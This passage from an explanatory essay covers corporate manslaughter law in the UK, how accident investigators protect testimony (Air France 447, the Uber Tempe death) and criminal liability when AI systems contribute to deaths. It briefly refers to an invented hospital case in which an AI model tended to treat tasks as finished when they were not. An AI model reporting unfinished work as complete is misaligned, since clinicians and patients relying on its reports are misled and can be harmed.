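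Individuals cannot be convicted under the Act, even for helping an organisation to commit the offence. They can be charged separately with gross negligence manslaughter, or with a health and safety offence that the organisation committed through their neglect. After two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, a court in 2022 fined Greenfeeds Ltd £2 million and sentenced a senior manager to 13 years in prison.

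### How many organisations have been convicted?

The CPS's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*, a reply to a freedom of information request, lists 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, of which 29 ended in a guilty verdict or plea. Roper had already counted 42 prosecutions and 29 convictions by April 2021, which at first looks inconsistent with the CPS list.

Most of the difference arises because Roper covers the whole United Kingdom and the CPS covers only England and Wales. Roper found no prosecutions in Scotland, and five of her convictions are from Northern Ireland. That leaves 24 in England and Wales, compared with 23 in the CPS table for the years up to 2020. The lists agree on convictions in every year except 2017, when Roper has one more. They match less well on failed prosecutions. Roper records the acquittal of a farming partnership in Exeter in 2019, but the CPS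 table shows no cases that year. The CPS warns that its figures come from an administrative system that can contain errors. Together the sources imply at least 34 convictions in the UK by the end of 2023.

More convictions have followed. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a law firm's review, includes a £1.75 million fine for Ward Recycling in 2024, after a loading shovel struck and killed an agency worker, and fines of £450,000 each for a building firm and a guttering company. Most of the earlier victims were workers, but two other recent convictions were over the deaths of people using the organisation's services or facilities. Fairytales Day Nursery pleaded guilty over the death of a 14-month-old in its care, and UK Athletics, the sport's national governing body, pleaded guilty over an accident that killed the Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei in 2017.

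### Does the Act mostly catch small firms?

Convictions up to 2021 support the claim. Of the 29 companies convicted, 25 had a turnover of £10 million or less, three were medium-sized, and only one, CAV Aerospace, with a turnover of £73 million, was large. It was convicted after a stack of metal collapsed on and killed a worker at a warehouse in Cambridge in 2011. Managers had received repeated warnings about overstocking, so prosecutors could prove what senior people had known, but they will seldom find such clear evidence.

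Large organisations have been prosecuted more often than the convictions suggest. Five of the 13 failed prosecutions Roper identified involved large or very large organisations. One of the six large organisations prosecuted was convicted, compared with 28 of the 36 others. In 2016 a judge ruled that Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust had no case to answer over the death of a woman after a caesarean, and dismissed the case. The trust had spent nearly £500,000 on its defence. Some of the small companies were in such financial trouble that they never entered a plea.

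A more recent case followed the same pattern. Alice Figueiredo, 22, died in 2015 while a patient at Goodmayes Hospital in east London, where staff had not removed items from the ward that she had already used to harm herself. In June 2025 a jury acquitted the hospital's NHS trust of corporate manslaughter but convicted it of a health and safety offence. Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal law in healthcare* discusses the prosecution and explains that a gross breach, which corporate manslaughter requires, means conduct bad enough to amount to a crime.

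Large firms might be rare among those convicted because they are safer or operate in safer industries. Many of the deaths occur in construction, farming and waste, which have a lot of small firms. But large businesses employ about two-fifths of private-sector workers in the UK, so one conviction in 29 is still very few. Safety also cannot explain why prosecutions of large organisations fail so much more often.

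### Has the Act failed?

Critics have called the law "unfit for purpose" and pointed to the small number of cases. The government had predicted 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, which would have meant at least 130 over 13 years. Roper thinks this benchmark is unfair. Cases take years to reach court, so she counts only the decade after the first case. She also notes that the government's forecast amounted to 3 to 4% of work-related deaths, and that such deaths have fallen. Applying that percentage to the decade's average of 145 deaths a year gives four to six prosecutions a year, or 40 to 60 in total, a range that includes the actual 42.

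Roper's adjustment is probably too generous to the Act. If 10 to 13 prosecutions a year were 3 to 4% of deaths, officials must have assumed about 330 deaths a year, but only 247 people died at work in the year before the Act passed. The official total must have included other deaths, perhaps of members of the public, whereas Roper applies the percentage to workers alone. Reducing the forecast in proportion to the fall in workers' deaths, from 247 to 145, gives about 59 to 76 prosecutions over the decade. On that basis, the Act has produced between half and three-quarters of the prosecutions the government expected. Prosecutions have also slowed, from 29 in the seven years to 2017 to 11 in the next six, according to the CPS table.

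Roper has better evidence that the Act improved on the old law. Prosecutors win about 69% of cases, up from 27%, and most convicted companies plead guilty. The success rate may have risen partly because prosecutors prefer easy cases against small firms. Her critics say the old law would have caught nearly all of those companies anyway. Roper replies that prosecutors might not have brought the cases, since they seldom did so under the old law, when more people were dying at work.

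Academics disagree most sharply about why large organisations escape conviction. Many blame the senior management test, but Roper points to the alternatives available to prosecutors. Prosecutors can convict an organisation of a health and safety offence for exposing people to a risk, without proving that the risk killed someone, and the defence must show that the organisation did everything reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, wins about 92% of its prosecutions. Three of the failed manslaughter prosecutions ended when the company pleaded guilty to one of these lesser offences.

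Those pleas do not settle the argument, because prosecutors may have accepted them out of doubt that they could prove senior management's part. Outsiders rarely learn why a plea was accepted. Roper would have preferred an offence based on management failure generally, as the Law Commission had proposed, and accepts that the senior management test could reproduce the problem the Act was meant to solve.

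It is even harder to establish whether the Act saves lives. The rate of fatal injuries at work roughly halved in the decade after the Act passed, but the rate had already been falling for decades, and jobs were moving out of heavy industry.

### Section 250: one guilty senior manager

Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has given prosecutors another way to hold organisations responsible. If a senior manager breaks the criminal law while using authority they have, or appear to have, "the organisation also commits the offence" (quoted in Gateley's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*). A 2023 Act had introduced the same rule for economic crimes, mainly in response to the Barclays ruling, and section 250 extended it to every offence. "Senior manager" means essentially the same as in the corporate manslaughter law.

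An organisation can be liable even if it did not authorise the manager's crime, as long as the act was of a kind that someone in that job would ordinarily do. The organisation need not have benefited, and taking reasonable precautions is no defence. Red Lion Chambers mention a concern, raised by academics in Parliament, that a company might be liable for a manager's dangerous driving between meetings. If so, it could presumably also be guilty of causing death by dangerous driving. The courts will have to decide whether driving to a meeting is within the scope of a manager's authority. If the conduct happened entirely abroad, the organisation is guilty only if the offence would have covered the same conduct by the organisation itself.

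Section 250 is much less useful for deaths that no one person caused. The main difference, which Alford, Fathers and Warke (2026) identify in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is that the 2007 Act is concerned with how senior management ran the organisation, whereas section 250 requires a senior manager to have committed the offence. Section 250 keeps the identification doctrine but extends the list of people whose offences can be attributed to the organisation. If five managers each made a moderate mistake, none of them is guilty of anything that could be attributed to their employer in this way. Section 250 would have helped the Herald prosecution only if one of the managers ashore had been guilty of manslaughter.

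Section 250 also fits awkwardly with health and safety law, as Clyde & Co explain. Health and safety law puts the main duties on the organisation, and a manager is guilty only if the organisation has already committed the offence. Under section 250, by contrast, the organisation is guilty because a manager has committed an offence. The firm expects section 250 to be more useful where a manager personally does something wrong, such as lying to an inspector or telling staff to ignore an enforcement notice.

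Nobody seems to expect a rush of cases. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in May that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version. Lawyers at a Red Lion Chambers discussion in July, including one from the Serious Fraud Office, thought that proving someone was a senior manager would probably take as much evidence as the old doctrine required.

### Does section 250 cover manslaughter?

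Several law firms say that section 250 allows a senior manager's manslaughter to be attributed to the organisation. Freshfields call it a "new, streamlined route for prosecuting workplace fatalities", and Travers Smith use gross negligence manslaughter as a practical example. Keystone Law's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the section "may" have this effect. Kingsley Napley suggest that prosecutors could use it where corporate manslaughter would be hard to prove.

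Neither Keystone Law nor Kingsley Napley mentions one obstacle, section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations". A senior manager can still commit that offence, but a company apparently cannot.

The argument that section 250 overrides section 20 rests on the wording and date of section 250. It applies when a senior manager commits "an offence", without exceptions, and Parliament could have limited it to certain crimes, as it had limited the rule in 2023. Parliament also passed section 250 later, and courts normally follow the newer of two conflicting Acts.

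Against this, courts are reluctant to conclude that a general Act has repealed a specific one without saying so. The 2007 Act is a complete scheme for organisations that kill people, with its own tests and exemptions, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to each prosecution. According to its official notes, prosecutions for corporate manslaughter "will in future fall under this legislation". If section 250 covers manslaughter, prosecutors could bypass that scheme, and a public body with an exemption under the 2007 Act might be liable through one of its managers. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

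Both readings are defensible, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. The more cautious reading seems slightly stronger, because Parliament could easily have repealed section 20 and did not. On that reading, section 250 would still apply widely, including to other offences that involve a death.

Section 250 may make less difference than the law firms suggest. The CPS says that, under the 2007 Act, senior managers' failings need not be gross and people below the board can count as senior managers. Keystone Law is therefore wrong that the Act requires proof that senior management's arrangements were "grossly deficient", and Freshfields is wrong to refer to a "board-level" failure. Section 250 would require more in one respect, because prosecutors would have to prove that a particular senior manager was personally guilty of manslaughter. It would help prosecutors most if a senior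 manager made one terrible decision in an otherwise well-run organisation, which the 2007 Act may not cover.

### The United States and Australia

American federal law allows a company to be convicted even if nobody senior committed the crime. Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of any crime an employee commits in the course of their job, provided, as Slaughter and May note, that the employee meant to benefit the company. In 1987 an appeal court held that a bank could be treated as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. But that ruling concerned knowledge, and it does not clearly let prosecutors combine several people's carelessness into a crime of negligence.

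In the United States, state prosecutors handle most deaths, and they can win convictions against very large companies. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. The fine was only about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed. French courts have also convicted large companies over deaths, including those on Air France flight AF447.

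Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closest to dealing with the problem of many hands. Prosecutors can prove that a company intended or was reckless about an offence by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company generally or in the part where the events took place. A British jury can consider similar evidence when deciding whether a breach was gross, but under the Australian Code the culture itself can establish the guilty state of mind.

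For offences of negligence, the Code also allows a court to add together the conduct of any number of employees, even if none of them was negligent enough to be guilty alone. English judges refused to do that in the Herald litigation, and Parliament has since allowed it only if senior management played a substantial part. The Australian provisions have had little practical effect in cases of death. They apply to federal offences, while the states and territories prosecute most killings under their own laws, and federal prosecutors have rarely relied on corporate culture.

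## Does punishing those involved get in the way of learning?

Safety investigators rely on people to reveal things that may reflect badly on themselves or their employers. A technician may be the only person who knows that her team routinely skipped a check. If a prosecutor could use her words against her, she would have a good reason not to mention it. Many safety specialists therefore want to separate learning from punishment. Bereaved families often reply that this lets the people responsible off too lightly.

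### The case for keeping them apart

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some causes of an accident exist only in people's memories, so investigators need candid testimony.
2. People who fear punishment are less candid.
3. The information they hold back would have helped to prevent later deaths.
4. Therefore the law should protect what people tell investigators, and investigators should not assign blame in their findings.

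Investigators need testimony more when machines recorded less. A flight recorder shows how far a pilot moved the controls, but nothing on board shows why an airline postponed a training course. The second premise is plausible, but people also keep quiet for reasons such as embarrassment or loyalty to colleagues, which legal protection for their testimony would not remove.

The conclusion also combines two proposals. One protects testimony by stopping prosecutors from using interviews. The other goes further by banning blame from the findings, and its defenders argue that witnesses would hold back if they expected the investigators themselves to judge them. Neither gives anyone immunity, because the police can still question the same people and examine the same wreckage.

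### How aviation and health care protect testimony

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international aviation rules, makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and keeps it separate from any proceedings about blame. Under the annex, countries should not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident authority, the BEA, cites a European rule that a safety recommendation must never create a presumption of blame or liability.

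British judges have upheld these rules. In 2016 the High Court ruled that a Norfolk coroner could not make the AAIB hand over the cockpit recording from a helicopter crash that had killed four people. In the same year it refused to let Sussex Police see what the pilot Andrew Hill had told the AAIB about the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, in which his jet killed eleven men on a nearby road. The court thought releasing such statements would discourage future witnesses, though it did let the police have film from cameras in the cockpit. Prosecutors used other evidence to charge Hill with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019. In 2022 a coroner concluded that the eleven deaths were unlawful killings. So protecting Hill's testimony did not prevent a prosecution or an inquest.

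HSSIB applies the same idea to health care in England. The Health and Care Act 2022 protects what people tell its investigators, including answers they were compelled to give. An investigator who discloses this material without authority commits an offence. HSSIB can pass on information about a serious and continuing risk to patients, but anyone else who wants protected material normally has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations. The power to compel answers needs this protection, because without it a nurse might be forced to help convict herself.

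HSSIB encourages candour by protecting witnesses, while the proposed Hillsborough Law would threaten officials with prison for misleading an inquest. The threat works best when somebody can check an official's account, for example by finding a document that the official left out. Protection matters more when a witness's memory is the only evidence, since nobody can prove that she remembers more than she admits.

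### Does reporting fall after prosecutions?

There is little direct evidence on this, and the best-known figures come from air traffic control, where controllers report their own mistakes and near misses. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept these reports confidential and protected controllers from penalties for what they reported. They filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Safety researchers also often cite a Dutch case in which controllers' reports fell by about half after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Schiphol airport.

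Both changes are large, but each was measured in one organisation before and after one event, with no comparison group. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity alone cannot explain the change there. A fall in reports would do less harm if the missing reports were all of trivial incidents, but the totals don't show whether they were.

The controllers in both countries feared being punished themselves, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects of convicting an employer. An engineer has less to lose by talking if her company faces a fine than if she faces prison, although the company's lawyers may tell her to say as little as possible. Health care could offer a useful comparison, because HSSIB's predecessor, which investigated from 2017 to 2023, lacked HSSIB's legal protection for testimony. A researcher could compare how much staff disclosed before and after HSSIB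 took over, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Why critics want consequences

Relatives often want someone held responsible for a death, and investigators who must not assign blame cannot give them that. Some families also distrust the process because investigators work closely with the manufacturer and the airline, and because the interviews stay secret.

Companies may also stay silent whatever the rules on testimony, because even a company that doesn't fear prosecutors may fear lawsuits, an expensive recall or a fall in its share price. If it would hide the same information anyway, giving up the threat of punishment achieves little.

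Finally, the people who receive safety recommendations don't have to follow them. European law only requires them to tell the investigators what they have done or are considering, much as the recipient of a PFD report must reply to a coroner. In its report on flight 447, the BEA asked for cameras that would record cockpit instruments, and complained that numerous recommendations on the subject over ten years had brought no "real progress".

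To weigh these arguments in a particular case, we would want to know whether the threat of punishment kept information from investigators, and whether the punishment achieved anything the investigation did not. In both the crash of flight 447 and the death of Elaine Herzberg, an automated system left a person to deal with a sudden emergency, and criminal proceedings followed.

### Air France flight 447

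On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were in charge.

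The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return.

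The warning's design probably added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the warning, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

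The BEA described the accident as a sequence of six events, five of which were things the crew did wrong or failed to do. It also listed factors that helped explain their behaviour. The copilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude, and the cockpit displayed no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to follow the procedure for unreliable speeds, and nobody had noticed the pattern. The BEA found that other crews had tended to treat similar stall warnings as false, so it thought another crew could fail to react in the same way.

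The BEA made 41 recommendations, all to regulators and other public authorities, not to Airbus or Air France. Both companies had already made changes. In April 2009 Air France had begun replacing the type of probe involved in the crash, and it modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. It finished replacing the probes within ten days of the crash, and that summer gave its pilots extra simulator sessions on unreliable speeds and stall warnings. Airbus recommended similar training to airlines in September.

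The threat of punishment did not prevent any of this. French judges placed both companies under formal investigation in March 2011, before search teams had recovered the flight recorders, and the BEA still produced a detailed report sixteen months later. But the crash is a poor test of whether that threat makes people less candid, because the pilots were dead and the recorders supplied much of the evidence about what they did. The companies' engineers and managers may have held back information, and the report would not show it if they had.

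### What the trials added

The criminal case took far longer than the safety investigation. Investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, and higher judges sent it to trial in May 2021, according to the key dates that the Paris appeal court, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), published with its judgment. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" between them and the crash, Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed to let "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" play out, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

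On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Under French law a company can be guilty through ordinary negligence that contributed only indirectly to a death, as long as the contribution is certain. That is a much lower standard of fault than the gross breach English prosecutors have to prove. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court's summary of its findings, lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France. All six concern matters that the BEA had already covered.

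| Issue | BEA, 2012 | Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit messages | No message clearly identified the fault. The regulator should study a dedicated warning. | Airbus should have added an explanatory message after the first incidents involving three probes. |
| Training | The copilots had no high-altitude training for this failure. Regulators should require regular stall exercises. | Airbus should have introduced a stall recovery procedure before the crash. Air France's training was inadequate. |
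| Severity rating | The assumptions behind the rating of "major" did not hold in this accident. | Airbus should have rated the failure "hazardous". |
| Incident reports | Crews' reports often lacked detail, and repeated failures to follow the procedure went unnoticed. | Air France did too little about its crews' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009. |
| Information for airlines | Airbus, the airline and regulators had exchanged a great deal of technical information. | Airbus's silence and delay held back training that would have prepared pilots. |

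The trials therefore produced few new facts about the crash, at least in the court's published summary, but they added a judgment about who should have acted and when. The BEA could recommend a better warning without asking whether Airbus should have provided one in 2008. The court's judgment may be more useful to a company deciding how to respond to a series of near misses, because it describes what a careful company would have done with the information available before anyone died.

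The finding on incident reports also complicates the argument about candour. Air France's crews did report the icing, and the court blamed the airline for handling their reports badly. Protecting people who report does little good if nobody acts on what they say. The court also criticised Air France for failing to establish a proper process for learning from reports, which suggests that a company would not be safer if it chose not to collect them.

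Some of the court's reasoning about causes is open to question. It held that a stall recovery procedure would have allowed the crew to react correctly, because experts believed the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. But the BEA found that the crew never realised they were stalling, and a recovery procedure does not help pilots who don't know they need it. The court could reply that training in the procedure would also have taught them to recognise a stall. That is plausible but hard to be certain of, which may be why the earlier court acquitted.

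The severity rating raises a similar problem. The appeal court held that Airbus, by keeping the rating at "major", had left EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, unable to order corrective action. Yet the BEA recorded that EASA had examined the icing incidents before the crash, agreed with the rating and decided not to make new probes compulsory. After the crash, EASA's test pilots tried the failure again in an Airbus simulator and still rated it "major". But they presumably knew the failure was coming, and the BEA thought surprise was a large part of what went wrong on flight 447.

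According to Arab News, the judges held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". That seems too strong. EASA had made its own decision about the probes, and nobody had charged it. The court was right to reject the companies' claim that only the pilots were to blame, but "solely" makes the same mistake by leaving out other contributors.

The verdict mattered a great deal to many of the families. Danièle Lamy, who leads the French victims' association and lost her son, said the pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). A pilots' union also welcomed the verdict. But Nelson Faria Marinho, who leads a Brazilian association and also lost a son, told reporters he wanted to see executives in prison, according to Newsday (2026).

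Each company was fined €225,000, the maximum, which Insurance Journal describes as a few minutes of either company's revenue. In Britain, the guideline range for a company of that size starts at £3 million. A fine this small is unlikely to deter a large manufacturer, so any deterrence has to come from damage to its reputation. Analysts told Insurance Journal that regulators were unlikely to change their view of the accident.

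The conviction is not final. Airbus (2026) pointed out that it contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court. That court reviews only the law, but it could order another retrial, according to the trade magazine Airways. Meanwhile, in September, a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair and fined it the same €225,000 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

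### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Like the BEA, it does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

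The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators sometimes met them.

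The system recognised 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system would not brake hard to make it less severe. The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber had removed other safeguards too. The car, a Volvo, came with emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated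 safety manager and no company-wide safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

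Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to record notes on the system. The logs showed that she had not. Candid testimony matters less where an automated system records what the people around it do. But the NTSB still needed Uber's employees to talk to find out why the company had removed the second operator and why supervisors ignored the cameras, because the logs didn't cover those decisions.

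Uber also made changes quickly. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also removed the delay before braking or was phasing it out. Uber still faced possible criminal charges then, so the threat of prosecution did not stop it from learning. It is harder to say whether the threat helped, because Arizona had also suspended Uber's tests and the company had its reputation to repair.

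The county attorney for Maricopa County, where Tempe is, passed the case to a neighbouring county because the office had previously worked with Uber. On 4 March 2019 the neighbouring county's prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and gave no reasons. Arizona had few rules for testing automated cars, so she may have found none that Uber had broken. Arizona law also generally makes a company guilty of a serious crime only if senior people took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

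Polk recommended that the police find out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Maricopa County's prosecutors took the case back, and in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

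The NTSB's recommendations depended on others' willingness to act. Companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars on public roads. The NTSB (2019) asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to make submission mandatory and to reply within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in time, but that June it launched a voluntary scheme for publishing information about tests.

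### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was the only person a criminal court punished for Herzberg's death. This illustrates the risk that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. A moral crumple zone is the human nearest an automated system, who takes the blame for the system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, often, the company behind it.

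Elish first presented the idea in 2016, two years before Herzberg's death. *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), a Slate article by the idea's originators, called flight 447 the "clearest example". The crash fits fairly well. The pilots had the controls, and the aircraft was recoverable for part of the fall, but the displays misled them and nobody had trained them for the situation. The BEA did not intend to blame them, yet five of the six events it listed are about the crew, and the companies argued in court that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. A ban on assigning blame can fail because readers tend to blame the first cause on a list.

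Vasquez is a less sympathetic example. She broke a rule against using a phone, and looking at the road might have saved Herzberg's life. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. But by the NTSB's figures, an attentive operator would have had more than an instant to respond, so it is hard to say that the court blamed her for something outside her control.

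Her control was also limited because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine gets better, an effect known as automation complacency. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without a crash, according to a statement by the NTSB's vice chairman. Uber gave her a task that people predictably fail at, then took away the colleague who might have noticed, and it did not check the cameras. She deserved some of the blame, but the prosecution's result resembles a moral crumple zone because several of the decisions that made the crash likely were Uber's, and nobody else received a criminal penalty.

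The clinician in the invented hospital case would be a clearer example than either. She followed the hospital's guidance on which closed alerts to check, so if prosecutors or managers singled her out, they would be punishing her for trusting the system as instructed.

Singling her out would also do the most harm to learning. The limited evidence on reporting concerns individuals who feared for themselves, and staff in other hospitals would see what had happened to her. Convicting a company would probably do less to discourage candour, since its employees would not risk their own freedom by talking. France convicted two companies over flight 447 without charging any individual, while Arizona cleared the company and prosecuted the operator. If a death must lead to a prosecution, the French approach seems less likely to silence the people investigators need to hear from, but its tiny fines and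 seventeen-year delay are not worth copying.

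## Who could be held criminally responsible when an AI system contributes to a death?

After the crash of flight 447, prosecutors could point to engineers who had underestimated a fault, and after Elaine Herzberg's death, to an operator who had been looking at her phone. In the invented hospital case, nobody's conduct looks that bad. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and argue that when a machine learns its own behaviour, there may be nobody to blame even in principle.

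### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, apply his argument to criminal law. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over what caused it.
2. A system that learns from data or experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.
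3. It makes no sense to blame the system itself.
4. So when such a system harms someone, there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child.

Engineers use machine learning for tasks such as driving because they cannot write rules for every situation, so some unpredictability comes with the method. Putting a person in charge may not restore control, because people are bad at supervising reliable machines and may have only seconds to react.

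Criminal law also has to decide how specific a person's foresight must be. Giannini and Kwik distinguish foreseeing that a particular family might die, that a car might hit a pedestrian, and that something might go wrong. Everyone who uses a machine knows that something might go wrong, so if that were enough for guilt, every fatal malfunction would be a crime.

Some scholars reject the third premise. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, discusses a proposal that courts could convict robots if people came to expect robots to obey norms, as they expect companies to. He thinks the comparison fails for now, because a company can make decisions through its managers, compensate victims and change its behaviour to avoid another fine, whereas a robot can do none of these things and cannot connect a punishment with what it did. Language models can now describe that connection fluently, which weakens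 the last point. But they own nothing to pay a victim with, and it is unclear whether a penalty would matter to them. A company can also retrain a dangerous model without a court convicting the model first.

### Blame for earlier decisions

The main reply to the argument's second premise is that people need only foresee the kind of risk, not the system's exact behaviour. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the robot pet would gallop. But a company that sells a heavy robot that teaches itself to move, for use around children, can foresee that it might hit one, and can limit its speed. Engineers often cannot predict a system's next output, but they can measure how often it fails. A court can ask whether the people who decided to build, release, buy and supervise the system as they did took enough care over that kind of risk. Thompson made the same point about executives, who need not foresee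 the particular slip.

The law can already hold people criminally responsible for deaths caused by their dangerous animals. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in a San Francisco apartment building. Like AI systems, the dogs learned, acted unpredictably and could not stand trial. There had been about thirty earlier incidents, people had told Knoller to muzzle and train the dogs, and she knew she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the courts eventually upheld the verdict.

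This reply does not need to find a culprit for every death. If a company tests a system well, the system's failure rate is low and everyone else takes reasonable care, a death may be an accident, like a rare fatal reaction to a properly tested medicine. Anyone who claims there is a responsibility gap needs a death for which somebody ought to be to blame and nobody is. Such a death is harder to find when companies can test a system before selling it. The best candidates involve systems that keep learning after sale, although a company could still be blamed for selling one without limits on what it can learn.

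The gap is larger in practice, partly because so many people contribute and partly because ignorance can protect them. Giannini and Kwik quote evidence to a House of Lords committee that the less people know about what a learning system is doing, the more easily they can deny liability. English law on individual liability makes this worse. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that killed him. The court held that a jury must judge whether the risk of death was obvious from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job properly.

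Nobody in the hospital case had measured the new model's tendency to treat tasks as finished. After Rose's case, prosecutors would find it very hard to convict any individual involved, including whoever should have ordered the measurement. Corporate manslaughter does not depend on anyone's foresight, so an organisation's failure to look for a risk can itself be the breach. Weigend also favours corporate liability, arguing that companies could in principle be held responsible for harm done by robots that they control and that operate for their benefit.

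### The hospital case under the 2007 Act

Prosecutors would have to prove every element of the offence separately against the hospital trust, the vendor and the model developer.

The trust clearly owed its patient a duty of care. It might argue that the purchase was a policy decision about public money, which the Act exempts, but buying one software product is probably too routine to qualify.

The vendor probably owed her a duty of care too. Since Donoghue v Stevenson in 1932, manufacturers have owed a duty to the people who end up using their products, even without a contract between them. A company that sells an agent to manage patients' test results knows that patients could be harmed if it fails. The vendor could argue that it relied on hospital staff to check the daily list, but that seems more relevant to whether it was careless than to whether it owed her a duty.

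The model developer's position is uncertain, because no English court seems to have decided whether a developer owes a duty of care to people affected by a customer's product. A judge might consider the developer too remote from the patient, since it sells a general model for thousands of purposes and had no dealings with the patient. But it had tested the new version on medical questions, so it had good reason to expect that customers would use it in medicine.

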